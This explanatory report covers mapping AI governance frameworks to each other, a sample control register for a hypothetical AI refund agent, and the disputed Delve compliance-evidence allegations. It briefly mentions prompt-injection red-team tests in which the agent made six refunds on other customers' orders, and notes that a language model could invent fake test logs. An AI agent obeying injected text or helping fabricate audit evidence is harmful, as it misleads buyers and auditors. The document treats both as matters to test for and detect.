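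Typed links can still be wrong. Govern 1.2 is about building the traits of trustworthy AI, including fairness, into an organisation's policies. The same table marks it as a subset, at strength 10, of a control on following recognised cybersecurity and data privacy practices. Its link to a different control, which explicitly mentions fairness and safety, is marked "intersects with" at strength 5. It's hard to see how good cybersecurity would stop a refund agent from refusing customers who write poor English. But the "subset" label is specific enough for a reader to dispute.

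### The same table, read in both directions

As with the Cloud Security Alliance's gap counts, a coverage percentage depends on which document supplies the total. Suppose the shop's vendor questionnaire has 10 requirements and a certification standard has 50. If the standard fully covers nine of the shop's requirements, and those nine correspond to 12 of the standard's, the overlap is 90% of the questionnaire but 24% of the standard.

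- The standard covers 9 of the questionnaire's 10 requirements, or 90%.
- The questionnaire covers at most 12 of the standard's 50 requirements, or 24%.

The second figure is a maximum because some of the shop's questions may be narrower than the requirements they correspond to. A certified vendor can therefore answer most of the questionnaire from its existing evidence. An uncertified vendor that answers all ten questions well has done less than a quarter of the work for a certificate. If either vendor writes "90% aligned", the shop should ask what the 90% is a percentage of.

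Scarfone and colleagues recommend examining pairs in both directions, even when a mapper needs only one, because the second pass can reveal links that the first missed. For Microsoft's crosswalk, starting from ISO's clauses and looking for matching NIST subcategories would have shown that none had been mapped to clause 4.2.

### Why links do not chain

Vendors with many customers often map their controls to one central catalogue and use other people's tables to get from there to everything else. This can create links between requirements that have nothing in common. Take three small sets:

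A = {refund cap, refund log}

B = {refund log, staff training}

C = {staff training, complaints channel}

A and B share the refund log, and B and C share staff training, but A and C share nothing. A vendor that has met every part of A has therefore made no progress on C, even though the mappings from A to B and from B to C are both correct.

Two requirements can both be marked as full-strength subsets of the same control without overlapping. In its tables for both documents, the Secure Controls Framework has a broad control called RSK-01, on running a risk management programme. Govern 1.5, on planning periodic reviews of the risk process, is a subset of RSK-01 at the full strength of 10. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) gives clause 6.1.2, on assessing AI risks, the same relationship and strength. But a company can assess the refund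 agent's risks properly and have no plan to review how it does so. Microsoft's crosswalk links Govern 1.5 to three clauses on carrying out assessments and treatment, but not to clause 6.1.2.

Some chains of mappings hold. If B contains everything in A, and C contains everything in B, then C contains everything in A, provided the mappers used the same rationale and the same version of B. The two Secure Controls Framework tables come from different releases of the catalogue, 2025.2 and 2026.1.

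In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried chaining on a large scale to link the attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to 73 tasks that protect the software supply chain. They collected 183 tables that link one framework to another and found 125 possible routes from the attacks to the tasks, but only 17 had data they could follow. One chain led from the theft of unsecured credentials, through two NIST documents, to the use of automated security scanning tools. That link isn't in their final mapping. The first version of the mapping kept only links the researchers had found with at least three of four methods.

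### What Dhiman thinks no table can fix

Better link types would fix much of what is wrong with Microsoft's crosswalk. Dhiman argues that some differences would remain, because NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act answer different questions. The last row of this table applies his argument to an imaginary version of the refund agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments:

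| | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard, with certification | Binding law |
| What it governs | The work of managing risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system | AI systems and the companies that supply or use them |
| How it determines risk | Measurement in context | The organisation's own assessment | Mainly whether the intended use is on a list |
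| Possible verdict | Low, after 3 wrong refusals in 500 test applications | Acceptable, if staff review every refusal | High-risk |

All three verdicts can be right at once. Credit scoring stays on the Act's list even when test results are good. A vendor that averaged the verdicts to "medium" would have a label that no auditor or regulator uses, and might overlook its legal duties.

Dhiman's single library of controls is therefore a register that links each control to its requirements and evidence but keeps the three risk verdicts in separate fields.

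One of his worked examples is a bank with an AI credit-scoring system. The bank first enters the system in its inventory and classifies it as high-risk under the Act. It takes its policies on areas such as data and incident reporting from ISO/IEC 42001, uses NIST's functions to organise how it identifies and measures risks, and follows the Act for its binding duties. It then keeps one set of records for all three: model documentation, tests for bias and performance, decision logs, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. If the bank's own measurements show little risk, it records that result but keeps the system's high-risk classification under the Act.

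The case for separate verdicts is convincing, and they require only two extra fields from a vendor. I am less sure that the whole register saves much effort, since Dhiman has not tried it in the field and the bank is hypothetical. He suggests testing it on a portfolio of real systems by counting the duplicated controls it removes and the gaps it finds, compared with a company that keeps separate lists. *UGAF-ITS* reports that a similar design replaces 37 documents with 20, a cut of 46%, but both counts come from the design itself, not from a company that tried it.

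His published table is also too coarse to copy. It links "risk and impact assessment" to all of NIST's Map and Measure functions, which together contain 40 subcategories. An accompanying machine-readable crosswalk is supposed to map individual obligations, which is the detail a vendor would need.

### A register entry for the refund cap

Here is how the vendor might record the $100 limit. The names, dates and results are invented, and the relationships run from the control to the requirement:

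| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | The payment software rejects any refund above $100 that lacks staff approval |
| Owner | The vendor's payments lead for the software, and the shop's operations manager for the amount |
| System version | Release 3.3, with the cap set at $100 |
| Evidence | The exported configuration, and the payment log from a red-team test of 200 attempts. No refund above $100 went through without approval |
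| Date | Test in October 2026, configuration exported on 1 December 2026 |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Manage 1.3, responses to high-priority risks. **Intersects with** |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment. **Intersects with** |
| AIUC-1, July 2026 | D003.2, rate or transaction limits. **Subset of** |
| Gap | No daily limit on the total refunded across many orders |
| Retest trigger | Any change to the cap, the payment software, the refund tool or its credentials, and otherwise every three months |
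| Links drafted and reviewed by | Drafted by a compliance analyst on 2 December, reviewed by a payments engineer on 3 December |

The rationale for all three links is functional, meaning the vendor compared what each side achieves in practice. Manage 1.3 calls for planned and documented responses to every high-priority risk. The cap is one such response, but its daily operation goes beyond planning and documentation, so the two intersect. The cap similarly intersects with Clause 6.1.3, since it is one treatment of one risk and the clause also requires a Statement of Applicability. D003.2 covers everything the cap does, as well as how often the agent can issue refunds.

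None of the three links is "equal", which is normal for a single control. The vendor would need several entries to meet any of these requirements in full. If it cited only the cap for Manage 1.3 in a questionnaire, it would overstate what it has done.

The entry also makes the test results look better than they were. The six refunds on other customers' orders belong under a separate control, so someone who saw only this entry would think the red team had found nothing. The vendor should attach the whole test report to both entries.

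The retest trigger doesn't include a change of language model, because the cap doesn't depend on the model. A new model only requires repeating the prompt injection tests, which have their own entry. If the shop raises the cap, the operations manager, who owns the amount, has to tell the vendor so that it can retest.

Keeping the links separate from the evidence helps when frameworks change. If NIST renumbers Manage 1.3 in its revision, the analyst edits one line, and the configuration and the payment log remain as valid as before.

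### Would another mapper draw the same links?

Many published crosswalks include no information about whether a second person checked them. Researchers have measured agreement in a few related cases, usually with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

People agree well when they judge links that someone has already proposed. In Hamer and colleagues' study, two researchers separately assessed 437 proposed links between attacks and protective tasks and reached a kappa of 0.85. In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people also reached 0.85 when they labelled 101 pairs of life-science rules as agreeing, diverging or silent, meaning that one document doesn't address the point. Their agreement was almost perfect on the "silent" label (0.98) and lower on whether two rules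 agreed or diverged (about 0.8). This suggests that empty rows in a crosswalk are easier to get right than the choice between "equal" and "intersects with".

Finding the links in the first place is harder. Hamer and colleagues used four methods: chaining, a language model, a comparison through ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and a reading of 106 reports on real attacks. These produced 4,458 different candidate links, and agreement between the methods was only 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Only 251 links, about 6%, turned up in at least three of the four methods. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the methods drew on different material, but a company using only one of them would have ended up with a very different table.

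Unofficial mappings can also differ from official ones. *AspisAI* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, compared seven of its author's mappings with NIST's official references. Four (57%) matched exactly, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family. With only seven cases, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 84%.

The results for language models are mixed. Hamer and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a task would reduce a given attack, and its answers matched the researchers' agreed answers on 82% of 150 pairs. Whether that is a good score depends on how many of the agreed answers were "yes". If only 10% were, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

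Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tested how well five models compare pairs of AI policy documents. The models scored each pair under 15 headings, such as red-teaming and data quality, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, a British research agenda with each of two White House documents. The researchers' scores were close to each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average, and 2 points is the difference between "largely aligned" and "limited overlap".

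Semitsu and colleagues also found that different models gave different results with the same instructions and documents, and they recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. The comparison may slightly favor the humans, because they saw the extracted passages and generated summaries before scoring and so started from the same material. The five models were also open-weight, and some were fairly small, so today's best models would probably do better. A vendor could sensibly have a model propose links and two people judge them, since people have been shown to agree when judging links.

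Software can check that a crosswalk is internally consistent, but a crosswalk can pass that check and still be wrong. The tool behind UGAF-ITS followed every link from 154 source requirements to 12 combined controls and found none broken. Yet the catalogue cites ISO controls numbered as high as A.18, and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 stops at A.10. A person comparing the catalogue with the standard would have caught the problem in minutes, and the project's planned second human check, on a sample of requirements, might catch it.

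Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample before the mapper does the rest, to limit individual bias. Few public mappings record whether such a review took place. A partial exception is Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), which compares NIST's 72 subcategories with his own AI Adoption Controls Framework. It records that he drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it himself the next day. He counts 47 subcategories as met directly and 25 in part. In his companion table, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), which has the same dates, he counts 48 of 65 items as met directly.

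That record covers each table as a whole, so it doesn't show how long Saxton spent on any one link, and no independent reviewer is named. He also had 137 items to cover across the two tables. The individual rows are more useful. Each has a confidence rating and marks every control as a direct or partial match, and many include a note on what is missing. For Govern 1.2, the Secure Controls Framework claimed full coverage from a cybersecurity control. Saxton gives only partial matches and explains that none of his controls requires an organisation to write the traits of trustworthy AI into its policies as a set.

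## When the evidence is disputed: the Delve allegations

A row in a vendor's control mapping is worthless if nobody ran the test it cites, even if it links the vendor's refund cap to the right NIST subcategory, labels the relationship correctly and has been checked by a second person. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying false evidence to hundreds of companies. Delve denies this. The allegations concern security and privacy audits, but companies that sell AI products use the same kind of software and show customers the same kind of reports.

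### What compliance software does

Compliance software copies records from systems a company already uses, such as its cloud account. It also offers template policies, tracks which requirements still lack evidence, and prepares a file for the auditor. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve collects the information, lets auditors review it on a dashboard, and gives the customer a draft report to edit. Delve says licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report.

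Software can do some of this work safely without much supervision:

| Step | Can software do it? | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Yes, if each record keeps its source and time | Read the current cap directly from the payment software |
| Track requirements | Yes | Warn that the next attack test is due in January |
| Write policies | Only a draft, which someone who knows the company must check | Notice that the template says $50 where the real cap is $100 |
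| Prepare the audit file | Yes, but the company remains responsible for its accuracy | Put the configuration, logs and test reports in one place |
| Choose the tests, judge the results and write the opinion | No, this needs an independent auditor | Decide to submit a $150 refund and see what happens |

### The accusation and the denial

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million.

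In late December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred clients to say that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to clients that human error had exposed the document, but that the fraud claims were false and their reports were still valid.

The full accusation followed in mid-March, and Delve published a denial soon afterwards. The accuser, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, writes under a pseudonym and claims to work for a former client. These are the main points in dispute:

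| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | Evidence that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place | These were templates, and customers were responsible for correcting them | Calendars, and the accounts of the people named as attending |
| Reports contained the auditor's conclusions before any auditor had tested anything | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | The auditors' dated working papers |
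| 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked set shared the same text | Common standards produce similar reports, and auditors supplied the templates | Test records for several clients, side by side |
| Only 14 integrations fetched data automatically | Delve supports more than 120 automated integrations and "subservices" | A list of which ones log in to another system, with their output |

DeepDelver also describes how one false statement can spread. A template policy listed safeguards that the writer's company didn't have. Delve's questionnaire tool then used the policies to answer about 70% of a customer's questions, and reported that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test when it had only run an automated scan.

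According to the writer, Delve had charged $6,000 for a SOC 2 audit, ISO 27001 certification and that penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have come to only $30 an hour, which should have made a buyer suspicious.

DeepDelver has a stake in the dispute. The writer admits the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and stayed silent about the wrong answers, so it has a reason to shift the blame. But the leaked reports are public, so other people can check the claims about the reports' wording.

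### What templates can explain

The leaked set contains 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. DeepDelver searched the reports for a sentence about scanning devices and found it in 493 of them. This repetition alone proves little, because Delve says it uses templates, and two companies can truthfully describe the same safeguard in the same words.

Identical test results are harder to explain. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 are Type 2, so an auditor should have tested the controls over a period. According to DeepDelver, every one concludes that the auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers in the three-month period. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be:

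0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

That is less than one in 500,000. Even with a 99% chance for each company, it would be only about 7%.

All 259 reports also contain the same grammatical mistake in a sentence about security incidents. In each, the result listed for the cyber insurance control doesn't mention insurance. Some drafts made from test data, with names such as "sdf", already included the auditor's report. Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

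Delve reportedly told a client that the drafts were only a starting point. DeepDelver compared one client's draft with its final report and found that only a digital signature differed, and says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Delve also describes the draft as coming before the auditors' tests. A template at that stage could reasonably have blank spaces for results, but it should not already say "no exceptions noted".

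At least one report, for the AI coding company Lovable, doesn't fit the pattern. A different auditor wrote its tests and conclusions, which DeepDelver considers specific to the client. DeepDelver still found Delve's standard description of the company's security in the report, including measures the auditor hadn't tested. An auditor can therefore test properly and still issue a report with false statements. Readers can look for untested claims by checking whether each safeguard in the description also appears in the list of tests.

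### What has happened since

Delve first responded by promising customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, along with letters from auditors confirming their engagement. It also said that its messages with the auditors would now go through channels the customer could see.

In early April the founders went further. Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and stopping all automation that interacted with audit workflows. It still denied fabricating evidence, but by making these changes it conceded that some automation had touched the audits. The changes also fit poorly with its March description of its auditors as "established firms used broadly across the industry".

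Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign. That may be true and could matter a great deal in court, but it has little bearing on whether the reports are genuine. Kaushik himself calls the leaked document "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including Lovable, announced moves to rival platforms. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls or testing.

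The dispute has also reached the courts, though indirectly. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action naming Delve began in a California federal court on 21 April. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a suit the law firm filed in the same court that day over data stolen from Mercor, an AI labour platform. At least one suit over that breach names Delve because of its compliance work for another company, so the two accounts may concern the same case. The claims in a complaint are unproven, and a case about stolen data could end without deciding whether Delve's reports were false.

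WeMoral also reports that the peer review body of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, told its reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and tests across an auditor's clients. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations as proven, so its account needs confirmation. But the reported instruction makes sense, because each client normally sees only its own report, while a peer reviewer can compare several.

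### No AI certificate in the leaked files

Delve also advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework. But all 575 leaked files are SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 forms, so they include no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so there could be no NIST certificate either.

DeepDelver says that Delve's platform didn't cover ISO/IEC 42001 and that Delve sent clients who wanted it to outside security consultants, who did the work by hand. If so, the alleged report generator had no part in that work. The allegations don't show whether the consultants' work was good, and they give a buyer no grounds for rejecting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate just because its holder used Delve.

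AI buyers are at risk because vendors can reuse SOC 2 reports as evidence for AI products. The refund agent's vendor might cite one for the security of its servers, and the Cloud Security Alliance accepts one as a route to Level 2 of its AI programme. An AI mapping could therefore rely on a false report even if every AI-specific row in the mapping was accurate.

### Checks that could expose fabricated evidence

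Each of these checks answers a weakness that DeepDelver describes:

| Check | Weakness alleged at Delve | What to request for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Many integrations were forms for uploading screenshots | An export from the payment software |
| Dates and identifiers | Screenshots of laptop settings showed no user or device | The release, model version, time and transaction number for each attack |
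| Auditor independence | Delve wrote the tests and conclusions for the auditor to sign | The names of those who chose the attacks, paid the testers and wrote the report |
| Sampling | Delve marked checks as passed for staff who had done nothing | Full records for 20 attempts that the shop chooses |
| Repeat tests | The report confirmed daily backups that the company didn't make | A second team's results from the same attacks |

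The shop has to choose the sample itself, since a vendor with fabricated records would offer its genuine ones. If 10% of a large set of records are fake, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.9²⁰). The shop also has to recognise the fake, usually by comparing the record with one the vendor doesn't control.

Fabrication is easier to detect in AI test logs than in written policies. A company can copy a responsible AI policy in a minute, and the text won't show whether anyone follows it. A log of 200 attacks on release 3.3 contains many details that have to agree with one another. If each conversation takes 30 seconds, running 200 in sequence takes 100 minutes, so a log that covers only five minutes needs an explanation, such as parallel testing. The agent's replies to 40 different attack scripts should also vary. Identical error messages from the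 payment software would be normal, but 200 identical replies from a language model would be as suspicious as 259 copies of the same typo.

A dishonest vendor could still use a language model to invent the whole log, including the varied replies. The vendor would find it much harder to alter the records of the payment provider, whose test service received the refund requests. With the vendor's permission, the shop could pick five transaction numbers and ask the provider to confirm the amounts and times. When the agent refused at once, there is no payment record, so the shop would need the model supplier's usage records or a repeat test to check those attempts.

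A repeat test of the agent won't match the first exactly, so if the vendor reported no successful injections and the second team gets two, the difference may be due to chance. But the refund cap should behave the same way every time, so a single unapproved refund of $150 would show that the setting had changed or that the original report was wrong.

The second team should also be independent of the first. According to DeepDelver, the AICPA's rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Delve's free repeat audits could help its customers, but Delve chooses the auditor and apparently pays for the work. A customer with serious doubts would do better to hire its own auditor. The engagement letters are even weaker evidence, since they show that a company hired an auditor but not what the auditor tested. Delve also offers customers the logs of its automated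 integration tests, and a buyer should ask to see those first.

### The UK's plan for AI assurance

Buyers of AI assurance, meaning outside checks on AI systems, often can't tell whether the checker is any good. The UK government set out to address this six months before the Delve allegations, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its roadmap. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, values it at about £1 billion, and identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

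DSIT found it hard to judge the quality of existing certifications for people who assess AI. None came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms rely on training their own staff.

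Assessors also struggle to get information from the companies they check. Some companies fear exposing trade secrets, and others have never kept the necessary records. DSIT says the access an assessor needs can range from documents alone to the inner workings of a model. A secure environment could let assessors test a system without taking confidential data away. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

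DSIT considered certifying assessors' methods and accrediting their firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work fully. It chose to start with the assessors themselves, by preparing for professional certification or registration. *AI assurance*, from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, describes the AI Assurance Consortium, which DSIT convened to develop the profession. BCS chairs the consortium.

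techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported the consortium's launch in June. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, build a skills framework and map the information that assessors need from clients. DSIT also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its successor could change these plans.

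Better training would help assessors recognise a weak attack test, but a professional qualification offers limited protection against fraud. SOC 2 already relies on licensed accountants with their own code of conduct, and the Delve allegations concern that system. The consortium's work on access to information may help buyers more. If it establishes that assessors should receive the original logs and be able to rerun tests, a vendor that offers only screenshots will have to explain why.
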